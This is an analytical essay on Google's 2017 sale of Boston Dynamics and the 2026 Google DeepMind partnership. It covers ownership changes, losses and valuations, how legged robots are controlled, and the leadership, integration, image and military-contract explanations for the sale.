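# Why Google sold Boston Dynamics and why Google DeepMind partnered with it in January 2026

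## Boston Dynamics, its owners and how its robots work

Boston Dynamics is an American robotics company based in Waltham, Massachusetts, with about 1,000 employees. It is best known for its legged robots, especially the humanoid Atlas and the four-legged Spot. Google bought the company in December 2013, offered it for sale in 2016 and agreed in June 2017 to sell it to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. On 5 January 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a research partnership with Boston Dynamics, which by then belonged mostly to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group. The partners plan to put Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's family of AI models for robots, into Atlas.

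Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His Leg Laboratory, first at Carnegie Mellon University and then at MIT, had worked out much of the science of machines that run and balance. Some of the company's earliest work was software, including interactive simulations that replaced training videos for the US Navy. It later built robots, many of them funded by military research money. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded BigDog, a four-legged robot from 2005 meant to carry about 150 kilograms beside a soldier over ground too rough for vehicles. The project ended because the robot was too loud for combat. PETMAN, a walking mannequin for testing chemical protection suits, led to the first Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid intended for search and rescue.

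Boston Dynamics was a 21-year-old research contractor with no robot on general sale when Google acquired it in 2013. The company says it first sold a commercial robot, Spot, in June 2020, three years after Google agreed to sell the company. A year later, hundreds of Spots were working in power utilities, construction, mining and other industries, and the company had unveiled Stretch, a warehouse robot that unloads trailers. Atlas remained a research robot for much longer. The company retired the hydraulic version in April 2024 in favour of an electric prototype, and the production version appeared in January 2026.

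### Three owners in eight years

| Buyer | Date | Share bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2013 | Whole company | Undisclosed |
| SoftBank | Agreed June 2017 | Whole company | Undisclosed |
| Hyundai Motor Group and its chair | Agreed December 2020, completed June 2021 | 80% | $880 million |
| Hyundai Motor Group shareholders | SoftBank exercised its option July 2026; press reported full ownership November 2026 | Last 9.65% | Undisclosed; press estimates from $325 million to about 500 billion won ($372 million) |

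Google never published what it paid for Boston Dynamics, and estimates conflict. The 2017 sale price is not public either, so nobody outside the two deals can tell whether Google made or lost money on the company. A profit or loss therefore cannot be used to explain why Google sold it.

The first firm valuation of Boston Dynamics comes from the Hyundai deal. Woo, in *Hyundai Motor Acquires 'Boston Dynamics' for 960 Billion KRW*, gives a price of $880 million for 80% of the shares, which matches the $1.1 billion valuation in the announcement. According to Lee, in *Hyundai Motor Completes Acquisition of Global Robotics Company 'Boston Dynamics'*, that 80% was split between Hyundai Motor (30%), the parts maker Hyundai Mobis (20%), the group's chair, Chung Euisun (20%), and the logistics company Hyundai Glovis (10%). SoftBank kept the other 20%, although Woo's report can be read as saying that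 Chung bought it.

The 2020 agreement also gave SoftBank a put option (a right to make the other side buy its shares) if Boston Dynamics had not listed on an American stock exchange. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reports that SoftBank used the option in July 2026, days before it would have lapsed on July 20. By then, capital increases and further investment by Hyundai had cut SoftBank's stake from 20% to 9.65%. If SoftBank neither bought nor sold shares, the total number of shares must have roughly doubled, which gives some idea of how much new money the company had needed.

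Hyundai Motor Group (2026) confirmed on 16 July that its shareholders were pursuing SoftBank's entire stake. On 18 November, *Hyundai acquires full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Leggett, 2026) reported that the carmaker had taken full control. "Full ownership" is slightly loose, since it includes the chair's private holding. In July, *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* (Lee, 2026) described a plan that would leave SoftBank and Google with no stake. Chung would hold 25%, Hyundai Glovis 12.5%, and HMG Global, an investment company jointly owned by Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis, 62.5%. The final split may differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

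Hyundai disclosed no terms in July. A month earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had put the price at $325 million in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*, while Nam's estimate was about 500 billion won. For a 9.65% stake, these prices imply a value for the whole company of between $3.4 billion and $3.9 billion, or a little over 5 trillion won at the upper end. That is at least three times the 2020 figure, though part of the rise is cash that shareholders had put in since.

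It is also far below Korean brokers' estimates. KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026), a Reuters story, cites Samsung Securities as saying that market estimates run from 50 trillion to 100 trillion won. At the bottom of that range, SoftBank's stake would have been worth about 4.8 trillion won, and SoftBank appears to have sold it for roughly a tenth of that. SoftBank may have wanted cash at once, but more likely it did not believe the estimates or did not expect a stock market to confirm them soon. Nam similarly argues that a shareholder who thought a listing was close would probably have kept its stake.

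Hyundai has no official plan to list Boston Dynamics. A senior Hyundai executive told Reuters that a listing in 2027 "won't be easy", and the group has published neither a timetable nor a target value. Song Ho-sung, the president of Kia, had earlier told investors that the group had not decided on a date or on whether to raise outside money (설, 2026, *정의선, 보스턴다이나믹스 인수과정서 개인 지분 확대할 듯*). Outsiders guess that the listing will happen in 2028, though one analyst at Meritz Securities guesses 2029 to 2030 and thinks Hyundai must gather operating data and improve the robots before it sells them widely.

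Boston Dynamics lost 528.4 billion won in 2025 and nearly 1.7 trillion won over the five years from 2021, according to a Hyundai Glovis filing that KSL quotes. The five-year loss is larger than the roughly 1.2 trillion won at which the 2021 deal valued the entire company. Buying out SoftBank doesn't help cover the losses, because the payment goes to SoftBank. Herald Business has therefore suggested that Boston Dynamics might issue shares again before any listing, and that Google might be among the outside investors who take part. That is speculation, and Google returned in January 2026 as a research partner.

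### From the bin to the rack

Hyundai plans to have Atlas start sorting parts at its factory in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembly from 2030. In its simplest form, sorting means picking a part from a bin and placing it in a rack. A new worker can learn to do this within minutes. For a robot, it involves at least four problems, and a company can be excellent at solving one of them and poor at solving the rest.

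To grasp a part, the robot has to locate it with a camera. The camera produces a grid of coloured dots, and software must work out which dots belong to one bracket in a heap of identical brackets. It must then estimate that bracket's exact position and orientation, using three numbers for each. Shiny metal and shadows make the estimate less accurate, and an error of a centimetre may be enough for the robot's fingers to miss the bracket.

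The next step is to decide which bracket to take out first, which free slot in the rack to put it in, which hand to use, and what to do if the bracket slips. In a conventional factory, engineers make these decisions in advance and write them into a program. The program works as long as bins, racks and parts stay where the engineers expected them. A general-purpose robot would have to cope with a rack that somebody has moved, or with a spoken instruction to leave the damaged parts behind.

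The next problem is moving the arm and hand. Engineers call the independent ways a robot or hand can move its degrees of freedom. An elbow that only bends has one. Because a part's pose takes six numbers to describe, an arm generally needs at least six degrees of freedom to bring the part to any position and angle within its reach. A seventh lets the elbow swing clear of the side of the bin while the hand stays put. Fingers add more, and each added degree of freedom gives the robot new ways to hold an object but also gives its controller another number to choose at each instant. Contact is even harder to handle because, once the fingers touch the bracket, the result depends on friction, grip force and whatever the bracket is tangled with, none of which the robot can measure well beforehand.

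A robot arm bolted to the floor needs nothing more, but a humanoid also has to stay upright. Suppose a 90-kilogram humanoid stands with its centre of mass directly above the middle of its feet and holds a 10-kilogram part 60 centimetres in front of that point. Ignoring the weight of the outstretched arms, the combined centre of mass moves forward by (10 × 60) ÷ 100, or 6 centimetres. On a foot 25 centimetres long, that is about halfway from the middle to the toe. If the centre of mass passes the toe, a robot that is standing still will topple unless it takes a step. The robot therefore has to shift its hips and ankles as it reaches and again when it lets go, making corrections many times a second.

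Boston Dynamics became known for robots that balance well, and for most of its history it used model-based control. Engineers write down the physics of the machine (the masses, the lengths of the limbs, the forces at the feet), design the behaviour they want, and have a computer solve for the joint movements that will produce it. This suits balance because the engineers know the robot's own body precisely. It works much less well for picking brackets out of a bin, because nobody can write down the equations for a heap whose arrangement changes with every pick.

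The alternative is to train a controller instead of designing it. In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and error against a score. A programmer might award a point for each bracket placed in its slot and subtract points for drops, falls and wasted seconds. The training procedure then adjusts the controller over a very large number of attempts to raise the average score. Most attempts take place in simulation, where a fall does no damage. But a robot that earns points only for a finished job may never finish one by chance, and so never earn a point to learn from. A controller tuned to simulated friction can also fail when the robot handles real metal.

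In imitation learning, people perform the task while a computer records the camera images and the movements that follow. Training then fits a model that produces similar movements when it receives similar images. No one needs to invent a score, but the demonstrations are expensive, and the model is reliable only near situations that they covered. If the hand drifts slightly off its usual path, the next image is less familiar and the next movement is slightly worse. These errors can build up until the robot drops the bracket.

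Many of the demonstrations use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for instance with a headset and hand controllers. Operators do this either to record examples for training or to get the work itself done. A film of a humanoid filling a rack may therefore be evidence only of good motors and a skilled operator, not of the robot's ability to choose its own movements.

### The two questions in dispute

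Google was strong in software that recognises images and learns from data, while Boston Dynamics was strong in balance and movement. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a few weeks after it bought Boston Dynamics, so the two organisations that became partners in 2026 had the same owner for more than three years.

Accounts differ on why Google sold Boston Dynamics. One is that a product it could sell was too many years away. Another is about people and reputation. Andy Rubin, the executive behind the robotics purchases, left in 2014, and critics of the period say that the companies never merged into one programme and that Google was uneasy about its robots' public image. A third is that the learning methods of the time could not yet make a legged robot see, decide and handle objects well enough to be useful. These explanations are compatible, and the dispute is largely over how much each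 one mattered.

Possible reasons for the 2026 partnership include changes in the AI models and the robot, and a new owner with car factories where the robot could be used. The terms of Google's involvement had also changed. In 2017 it owned Boston Dynamics and bore its costs, whereas Hyundai and the other shareholders have borne the losses of the 2020s. A research partnership carries much less risk than ownership, so Google could reasonably enter one on weaker evidence that humanoid robots will be profitable.

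## The view that Google left because a product was too far off

On 11 November 2015, Jonathan Rosenberg, a long-serving Google executive who had taken charge of its robotics division, told a meeting of the division that it could not spend "30-plus percent" of its resources on work that would take ten years. He also wanted it to cover its costs within a few years. The division, known internally as Replicant, held the robot companies that Google bought in 2013. HRI Podcast's *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* (2022) links his remark to the conclusion by executives at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that Boston Dynamics would not bring in substantial revenue any time soon.

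The minutes ended up on a forum for Google employees, and Bloomberg News quoted them on 17 March 2016 in the article that revealed the planned sale. Rosenberg was speaking to colleagues rather than the public, so the minutes are good evidence of what he thought. They are weaker evidence of what decided the sale, because he was one of several executives. But Tobe recounts in *Google puts Boston Dynamics up for sale* (2016) that two people familiar with Alphabet's plans gave Bloomberg much the same reason, saying that Boston Dynamics was "not likely to produce a marketable product in the next few years".

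Having a product to sell is a much easier test to meet than covering costs. Boston Dynamics went on to sell robots for years while losing money every year. Much of the disagreement over whether the executives were right comes from confusing these two tests.

Part of the case for selling is that profit is worth less today the longer it takes to arrive. If, for illustration, an investor wants a return of 15% a year, a dollar of profit is worth about 66 cents today if it arrives in three years and about 25 cents if it arrives in ten. The ten-year project has to earn about 2.7 times as much to be equally attractive, even before the investor allows for the chance that it fails. Any manager with a fixed budget faces the same problem, and Rosenberg complained that one slow project was taking up nearly a third of his.

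Boston Dynamics also had little that Google could have sold sooner. It had about 80 employees at the time of the purchase, Tobe writes, and many millions of dollars in military research contracts. Such contracts pay for a prototype and a demonstration, and don't require a robot that a customer can afford or a technician can repair on site. Vanian (2016), in *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company*, contrasted its machines, designed for military purposes, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which people could already buy. A film of the hydraulic Atlas walking through snow drew almost 15 million viewers shortly before the sale became public, but the company had no product for them to order.

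Some of the best support for Rosenberg comes from Robert Playter, chief executive of Boston Dynamics from 2019 to 2026. He told US senators that robots face a "fundamental rate limit" that pure software does not, because somebody has to manufacture them reliably and affordably. He thought widespread adoption would therefore probably take many years (Playter, in *Robert Playter Statement*). Google was used to products it could copy to another million users at almost no cost, so it would have found that limit harder to accept than a carmaker would.

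### Alphabet's budgets and the search for a buyer

Google had reorganised in 2015 under Alphabet, a new holding company that separated search and advertising from more speculative ventures. This made it easier to ask what each venture cost and when it would make money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google gives up on robots, looks to sell Boston Dynamics* (2016), Alphabet was trying to make sure every unit had a reasonable strategy for earning revenue. Silicon UK's *Google’s Alphabet Places ‘For Sale’ Sign On Boston Dynamics* likewise took the sale as a sign that Alphabet wanted real income from its "moonshots", its name for ambitious long-term projects.

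But Alphabet did not apply this rule consistently. By March 2016 it had moved its robot effort into X, its research division, which was also working on self-driving cars, delivery drones (Project Wing) and kites that generate electricity (Makani). These were long-term bets too, and Alphabet kept funding them, so being far from a product cannot have been enough on its own to get a project sold.

Rosenberg's sentence suggests a narrower reading, in which the 30% mattered as much as the ten years. A division that can fund a ten-year project with 5% of its budget may not be able to fund one that takes 30%. If so, Alphabet might have kept a smaller or cheaper Boston Dynamics. Alphabet as a whole could easily have afforded the company, so the spending limit Rosenberg described was one that Alphabet had chosen to set for the division.

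Bloomberg named two possible buyers, the Toyota Research Institute and Amazon, which makes robots for its own warehouses. Google and Toyota declined to comment and Amazon did not respond, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google puts Boston Dynamics robotics company up for sale*. Neither Toyota nor Amazon bought the company, though the Toyota institute later worked with it on AI. Alphabet announced the sale to SoftBank on 8 June 2017, almost fifteen months after the first report. The delay does not suggest that buyers thought a product was close, though Alphabet may have asked too high a price.

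### What Boston Dynamics sold, and what it lost

Spot already existed when Rosenberg spoke, having made its public debut in 2015. It had customers by November 2019, when Marc Raibert, the founder, gave the interview published as *Boston Dynamics CEO on the company's top 3 robots* (VentureBeat, 2019). Raibert described Spot as the robot for today, a warehouse robot called Handle as the one for tomorrow, and Atlas as the one for the future. Kim (2026), in *Tesla's Humanoid Rival Has Arrived*, dates Spot's commercial launch to 2019. Boston Dynamics dates it to June 2020, when anyone in a suitable line of business could buy one.

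Whether the March 2016 forecast was right therefore depends on how long "the next few years" is. Spot reached its first customers about three and a half years after the forecast and went on general sale after a little more than four. Stretch, which took the warehouse role Raibert had expected Handle to fill, followed in 2023, seven years after the forecast.

Rosenberg's ten-year estimate was close for the humanoid, though ten years is a round number and some of the match is luck. The ten years ended in November 2025, and Boston Dynamics unveiled the production Atlas in January 2026. Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*, reports that all of that year's output would go to a Hyundai training centre and Google DeepMind, with more customers to follow in 2027. If Google had bought Boston Dynamics for its humanoid, it would have waited at least as long as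 Rosenberg feared.

Sales of the other robots grew slowly. By 2022 more than 1,000 Spots were at work in 35 countries, at an estimated price of $75,000 each, according to *Hyundai Motor's bet on robot dog befalls murky outlook* (Kan, 2024). At that price, 1,000 robots would bring in $75 million before accessories and service. Boston Dynamics lost 452 billion won in 2021 and 2022, or about $335 million at the exchange rate Kan uses. A later company post put the number of Spots at more than 1,500.

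Kim describes mounting deficits, heavy research spending and low profitability during the SoftBank years but gives no amounts. Hyundai's listed companies have reported Boston Dynamics' losses since 2021. The loss figures below combine Kan's number for 2021 with Hyundai Glovis disclosures quoted in *Inside Hyundai’s calculated silence on Boston Dynamics* and, for 2025, in KSL's Reuters story. Revenue is available only for 2022 and 2025. The 2022 figure comes from *Boston Dynamics*, a page by the data aggregator Craft, and is less reliable than the 2025 figure, which comes from Bizhankook's *Boston Dynamics' Valuation Approaches 30 Trillion Won*.

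| Year | Revenue (billion won) | Net loss (billion won) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 197.0 | – |
| 2022 | 66.8 | 255.1 | +29% |
| 2023 | – | 334.8 | +31% |
| 2024 | – | 440.5 | +32% |
| 2025 | 150.1 | 528.4 | +20% |

Kim gives a much lower loss for 2021 than Kan does, 110 billion won. The five-year total of 1.7558 trillion won in *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저* (송, 2026) can only be reached with Kan's figure, while KSL's "nearly 1.7 trillion" fits Kim's. Kim's figure probably leaves out the months before Hyundai took control in June 2021.

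Rosenberg had asked for revenue that covers costs. If revenue plus net loss roughly measures the company's spending, Boston Dynamics' revenue covered about 21% of it in 2022 and about 22% in 2025, a decade after the meeting. Sales more than doubled between those years, but spending rose about as fast, so on these two data points the company made almost no progress toward his target.

The company told Crowe that in 2025 it deployed more than 500 robots and took in around $130 million in revenue from Spot and Stretch. Bizhankook's figure of 150.1 billion won is lower, at about $112 million using KSL's exchange rate from September 2026. The $130 million may include orders or payments that the accounts assign to another year, but nobody has explained the gap. Either figure comes to more than $200,000 for each of 500 robots, far above the price of a Spot, so Stretch and the servicing of older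 machines must have brought in a good part of the revenue.

Stretch has the largest known order. The logistics company DHL signed up for more than 1,000 additional units, according to a TIME profile reproduced on Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* page. That is about twice as many robots as Boston Dynamics deployed in 2025 across all models. The deal may be less binding than a purchase order, since Komo's *What is Boston Dynamics?* describes it as a memorandum signed in May 2025, which usually commits the customer to less. DHL already had experience with the robot, and Hyundai Motor Group said in January 2026 that Stretch had unloaded more than 20 million boxes since its launch.

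Full-year results for 2026 are not out yet, but events during the year point to more spending. In June, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a $100 million conversion of a building in Waltham and said it expected to create 1,250 jobs by 2033. Its owner's shareholders had grown impatient for sales. Hyundai Motor's shares rose 5.9% in a day in February when Playter's departure became known, and Reuters' *CEO of Boston Dynamics to step down* (2026) attributes the rise to hopes for faster commercialisation. In October the company hired Rohit Prasad, who had run Amazon's work on Alexa and artificial general intelligence. 황 (2026), in *현대차 로봇사업 '수익화' 시동 첫 단추*, describes his task as turning humanoids into real income. Rosenberg had asked for roughly the same thing eleven years earlier.

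Brokers expect the income to arrive quickly. IBK Securities, quoted by 송, forecasts revenue of 10.876 trillion won in 2030 from 65,000 robots, which would require revenue to more than double every year from its 2025 level. A fund manager at IBK Asset Management, a separate business, told Reuters that humanoids might take far longer to replace workers on an assembly line. Given the last ten years, the fund manager's view is easier to believe.

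### Did the sale itself delay the product?

It is hard for a company to launch a product while it is up for sale. Good engineers look for safer jobs, suppliers hesitate to sign long contracts, and a customer about to buy a $75,000 robot wants to know who will repair it in three years. If Alphabet's executives decided in late 2015 that no product was coming, and then spent until June 2017 looking for a buyer, the search may have helped make their forecast come true.

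The dates give this objection some support. Raibert could talk about Spot's customers about 29 months after SoftBank agreed to buy the company. Counted from Rosenberg's meeting, 29 months would have ended in April 2018, well within "a few years". Tobe also reports that Aaron Edsinger, a robotics director at Google, had wanted to develop a low-cost electric four-legged robot with Boston Dynamics, but the collaboration stalled. Spot, the company's first commercial success, was an electric four-legged robot.

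This comparison assumes that Boston Dynamics made no progress on Spot while it was for sale and that the necessary parts and software were as good in 2015 as in 2017. Neither assumption is likely to be entirely true, so April 2018 is an optimistic date. Still, a determined owner could plausibly have sold a robot sooner. The executives were probably too pessimistic about how soon Boston Dynamics could have a marketable product, and their decision may have delayed one by a year or two.

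The objection is much weaker against Rosenberg's demand that revenue cover costs, because a shortage of money or commitment doesn't explain the size of Boston Dynamics' later losses. SoftBank owned the company for about three years after the deal closed, put Spot on the market and then, by Kim's account, sold because of the losses. Hyundai has had more than five years, a strong reason to succeed, and no wish to sell. *The Future Lies in Robot Listing*, in The Asia Business Daily, estimated that the Hyundai side had put in over 500 billion won of extra capital by the middle of 2024. Hyundai Glovis alone added another 89 billion won in 2025, according to Bizhankook. If the other Hyundai shareholders paid in proportion and SoftBank paid nothing, which would fit the fall in SoftBank's stake, the company raised roughly 700 billion won that year.

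These owners chose to take on some of the losses. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics lays off 45 employees across company* quotes a message in which Playter said that the workforce had nearly quadrupled since 2021 and admitted that the company was "burning through cash at a rate that exceeds our commercial progress to date". Part of that cash went on Atlas, which had no paying users. A Boston Dynamics that made only Spot and Stretch, with a few hundred staff, might have broken even. The losses show that developing a humanoid as well is expensive, but no one has published separate accounts for each robot, so they don't prove that Google couldn't have built a small, profitable business in four-legged robots.

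An owner can also be right that profits are ten years away and still be wrong to sell, because somebody may later pay more for a company that has never made a profit. The Asia Business Daily calculates that Hyundai Glovis paid about 117,000 won a share in 2021 and that new shares cost about 118,000 won in 2024. The price the owners paid had hardly changed after three years of selling Spot robots and the launch of Stretch. SoftBank appears to have received more when it exited in July 2026. Press estimates of its price work out at roughly 180,000 to 206,000 won a share, if it still held the shares it had kept in 2021.

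That is a gain of about 9% to 12% a year over five years, nearly all of it since 2024, when investors became excited about humanoids. It is less than the 15% in the example above, which is itself a modest return to require from a loss-making robot company. Judging by the prices buyers have paid so far, Alphabet gave up a fairly ordinary investment. However, the 2020 agreement may have influenced the price, and Google's exit will look worse if the Korean brokers' much higher valuations turn out to be right.

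## The view that leadership, integration and public image drove Google out

Slow revenue doesn't explain why Alphabet sold Boston Dynamics but kept its other long-term bets, so something else probably counted against the company. People who followed the period closely mention that the executive who bought it had left, that its engineers worked badly with Google's, and that its robots frightened people. These explanations rest on different evidence and don't all fit the dates, though they are often presented together as one story of a botched acquisition.

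### Rubin's plan and the people who inherited it

Andy Rubin had built Android, Google's phone software, and stopped running it in March 2013. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, gave him a free hand in robotics, according to Business Insider's *Google's robot group struggles to fill leadership vacuum* (2015). Rubin led nine acquisitions, and Google spent an estimated $50 million to $90 million on eight of them before the end of 2013. Besides Boston Dynamics, he bought Schaft, a Japanese maker of humanoid robots, and Redwood Robotics, whose robot arms suited factory work. One employee said Google bought companies that had done something exceptional in either software or hardware because a robot needs both to be excellent.

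Google executives called the project a "moonshot" in the New York Times article *Google Puts Money on Robots, Using the Man Behind Android* (2013), and Rubin told the newspaper that it needed a ten-year vision. Two years later, Jonathan Rosenberg was complaining about work that would take ten years. His objection to a timescale that Rubin had accepted is the best evidence that the change of leadership mattered.

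Google confirmed Rubin's exit on 30 October 2014 and said he would start a company to support hardware startups, according to Fortune's *android co founder is leaving google* (2014). Accounts of his reasons differ. He told Business Insider that he left once "the team was assembled and the strategy was defined". Engadget's *Android co-founder Andy Rubin is leaving Google* (2014) cited a report of a problem with the structure of his team. techyes' *Google robotics schaft japanese bipedal shut down* (2018) reported that he left with a $90 million package after accusations of sexual harassment. Rubin has denied misconduct. In none of these accounts had Google lost faith in robots, so his departure looks more like a cause of the division's troubles than a symptom.

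James Kuffner, a research scientist in the group, took over. He was an expert on humanoids but had never developed a product, and he lasted about six months. Rosenberg replaced him in April 2015. According to Business Insider's *Google plucks an old hand off the bench* (2015), both men were stopgaps while Page looked for a permanent head. Google didn't find one, and in December 2015 a spokesperson told Business Insider that Replicant would move into X.

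That was less than fourteen months after Rubin left. Hans Peter Brondmo joined X in January 2016 to help decide what to do with the staff and technology of the nine companies. In an essay excerpted in OODA Loop's *Inside Google's 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body*, he recalls that people were confused and that Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, were offering direction in their "spare time".

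Rubin did leave a rough plan. In his farewell email, he promised a set of first products before 2020, as a foundation for later consumer products. He also says that three people had volunteered to take everything on. But Business Insider's sources said that nobody who remained knew how to tie the acquisitions together, and a member of the team said a year later that the group still had to "commit to a particular direction". Apparently, little of the plan had survived except the deadline. Rubin may have had a fuller strategy in mind, but his successors couldn't follow it.

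Rubin's deadline was close to Rosenberg's. "Before 2020" left about four years from the November 2015 meeting, which is a fair reading of Rosenberg's "a few years". But Rubin had promised version 1.0 of some products by then, while Rosenberg wanted revenue to cover costs. Boston Dynamics roughly met Rubin's target with Spot, though it sold the robot to industry rather than households.

If Rubin had stayed, he would probably have defended the project after two years, because he had asked for ten. It is much less certain that he could have kept defending it through a decade of growing losses. He had personally pitched the strategy to each firm he bought, and he thinks they saw him as "their sponsor". According to Business Insider, Marc Raibert was especially taken aback when Rubin left.

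Rubin's absence therefore helps explain why Google lost patience as early as it did. It doesn't explain why Google chose to sell, because a caretaker who inherited a robot company that covered its costs would have had little reason to sell it.

### Boston Dynamics and Google's other engineers

Raibert says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert* that Boston Dynamics had no outside investors until Google bought it. The company had run itself for two decades. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google looks to sell robot-maker Boston Dynamics* reports that it was disappointed to become part of Replicant instead of a standalone company, and that its engineers were reluctant to work with Google's. Demaitre (2016), in *Google, Boston Dynamics Part Ways*, recounts that Aaron Edsinger, whose plan for a low-cost four-legged robot with the company had stalled, wrote of "a bit of a brick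 wall".

There is less evidence for this view than the number of reports suggests, because the Christian Science Monitor, Demaitre and 9to5Google all rely on Bloomberg's March 2016 article and its leaked documents. Edsinger's remark is authentic, but it gives only one side of a dispute.

Business Insider's own reporting from November 2015, before the leak became public, described problems beyond Boston Dynamics. Replicant's teams were in California, Massachusetts and Tokyo, and some staff were frustrated at working in relative isolation. A former senior Google executive described the teams as companies "who didn't know or care about each other". On this account, Boston Dynamics was one of several isolated teams that Google had done little to bring together.

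Raibert defended his company at the November 2015 meeting. According to Bloomberg, he said that the work in Boston was the only way to get to a product, and that his group was more practical than people thought. Later interviews suggest that the two sides disagreed about something more important than manners.

Robert Playter described the disagreement in a 2023 interview carried by Podchaser. Page liked products that pass a "toothbrush test", meaning people use them every day, and he wanted a robot for the home. Playter thought such a robot would have to cost a few thousand dollars, while Boston Dynamics was building machines that cost hundreds of thousands, perhaps a million. Page suggested making them very cheaply. The company wanted to build the best hardware it could and simplify it later, because it thought balance was hard enough to work out without the added faults of a bad machine.

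Edsinger's low-cost quadruped was the kind of robot that Page wanted and that Boston Dynamics thought premature. Nobody involved has said that this is why he met resistance, but it is a more convincing explanation than simple clannishness. The company did take direction from Page on other points. Raibert recalls Page asking for a robot of about 60 pounds that would be less intimidating in a house. Boston Dynamics built an all-electric prototype of that size, which led to Spot. While the company was up for sale, Raibert said on stage that it was working to bring costs down from prototype to product levels, according to Business Insider's *Google's robot lab Boston Dynamics just showed off its newest robot on-stage*.

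Both sides turned out to be partly right about price. Industrial customers could afford Spot, because a stopped production line costs them far more than a robot. But in 2021 Unitree, a Chinese company, began selling a four-legged robot for $2,700. Although it could do much less than Spot, it shows that Page's idea was more premature than foolish.

Sources also conflict on where Boston Dynamics belonged within Google. 9to5Google says that it never became an integrated part of Replicant, while The Christian Science Monitor says that Google put it there. TechRadar's *Google is selling the company that builds those freaky cheetah robots* places it in X. According to Hollister (2013), in *Android founder Andy Rubin's secret Google project*, the robot group was separate from X at the start. Boston Dynamics could therefore have joined X only with the rest of Replicant in December 2015, and Bloomberg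 reported that it did not. Brondmo writes that X had agreed to take in "all the robot people", but he was describing the general plan, not listing companies.

Boston Dynamics most likely belonged to Replicant on paper, worked largely apart from it, and never joined X. TechRadar probably assumed it had moved with everyone else. If this is right, Alphabet had more or less decided by December 2015, three months before the public heard of a sale, that Boston Dynamics had no place in its robotics work.

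Poor integration alone probably doesn't explain the sale. DeepMind, which Google bought in the same winter, stayed in London, guarded its independence and lost money for years. Google kept it because its research was useful elsewhere in the company, for example in the data centres, whereas software for keeping a robot upright did nothing for search or advertising. A large company can tolerate a subsidiary that keeps to itself if it is useful or profitable. Boston Dynamics was not profitable, and keeping to itself made it less useful than it might have been.

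### The emails about the Atlas film

Boston Dynamics' February 2016 film of the hydraulic Atlas in the snow also showed a man shoving the robot with a hockey stick. Courtney Hohne, a communications director at Google, emailed colleagues that the technology press was excited but that she was also seeing "negative threads about it being terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". According to Bloomberg, she asked them to distance X from the film. She also didn't want to prompt reporters to ask where Boston Dynamics really belonged within Google.

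The emails are good evidence that Google's publicists were uncomfortable. Vanian went further and opened his article by stating that Google "wants to rid itself of humanoid robots". Demaitre said only that the robots' popularity may have hurt the partnership. No published email shows an executive citing public fear as a reason to sell.

Reactions to the film can also hardly have started the sale process, because it appeared more than three months after Rosenberg's meeting and about two months after Google announced Replicant's move into X. Bloomberg revealed the planned sale only about three weeks after the film appeared. Hohne was the spokeswoman for X, so if Boston Dynamics was never part of X, her request was partly meant to stop the press from crediting or blaming the wrong division.

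Worries about Boston Dynamics' image existed earlier. *Google Adds to Its Menagerie of Robots* (2013), another New York Times article, reported when the purchase became public in December 2013 that a film of BigDog had drawn more than 15 million views and that the company's videos often prompted comparisons with the killing machines of the "Terminator" films. Google therefore knew about the image problem when it bought the company. Page was responding to the same problem when he asked for a less intimidating robot, and his request led to a better product rather than a sale.

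Raibert doubts that people are as frightened as the press says. He told Fridman that when he takes Spot to his talks, people want to pet it, dress it up and pose for pictures with it. He admits that these audiences may be self-selecting. Spot, a yellow robot the size of a dog, is also easier to like than the hydraulic Atlas. But self-driving cars raised fears about safety and jobs too, and Alphabet kept its self-driving business. Bad publicity may have made executives less willing to argue for Boston Dynamics, but it probably would not have made them sell a business that was making money.

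### Military contracts and armed robots

When Google bought Boston Dynamics, its executives said they would honour the company's existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor, according to *Google Adds to Its Menagerie of Robots*. The contracts included one for $10.8 million to supply DARPA with the first hydraulic Atlas robots. By November 2015, Business Insider was reporting that Google had a firmer policy of not pursuing any new military business.

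This policy was partly about reputation. It also turned away Boston Dynamics' main customer, which worsened the lack of revenue that Google's executives later objected to. The company had won nearly $140 million in Defense Department contracts since 2000, according to Search Engine Journal, or around $10 million a year. HRI Podcast says that ending military work cut off the company's revenue, and puts its reported cost to Google at about $50 million a year. At the old average rate, military contracts would have paid for about a fifth of that.

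However, Boston Dynamics was already losing the military as a customer. Playter says the company originally put itself up for sale because it expected the government to cut back on robotics. The Marine Corps then tested LS3, a larger successor to BigDog designed to carry 400 pounds, and rejected it as too loud. Demaitre writes that Spot was quieter but could not carry enough or act independently enough to help soldiers. If Google had not objected to defence work, Boston Dynamics would have brought in some more income, but probably not enough to satisfy Rosenberg.

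No public document links the sale to a fear of building weapons. Google published its formal rules on the subject, its AI principles, in June 2018, a year after it agreed to sell the company. They followed a staff protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage. The principles ruled out weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms, but allowed other work for armed forces. They may reflect unease that already existed in 2016, but they cannot have caused the decision to sell, which Google made two years before it published them.

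Google removed the list of forbidden uses in February 2025, eleven months before it announced the partnership with Boston Dynamics. There is little reason to connect the two events, because the 2018 principles would not have stopped Google from helping a humanoid robot sort car parts.

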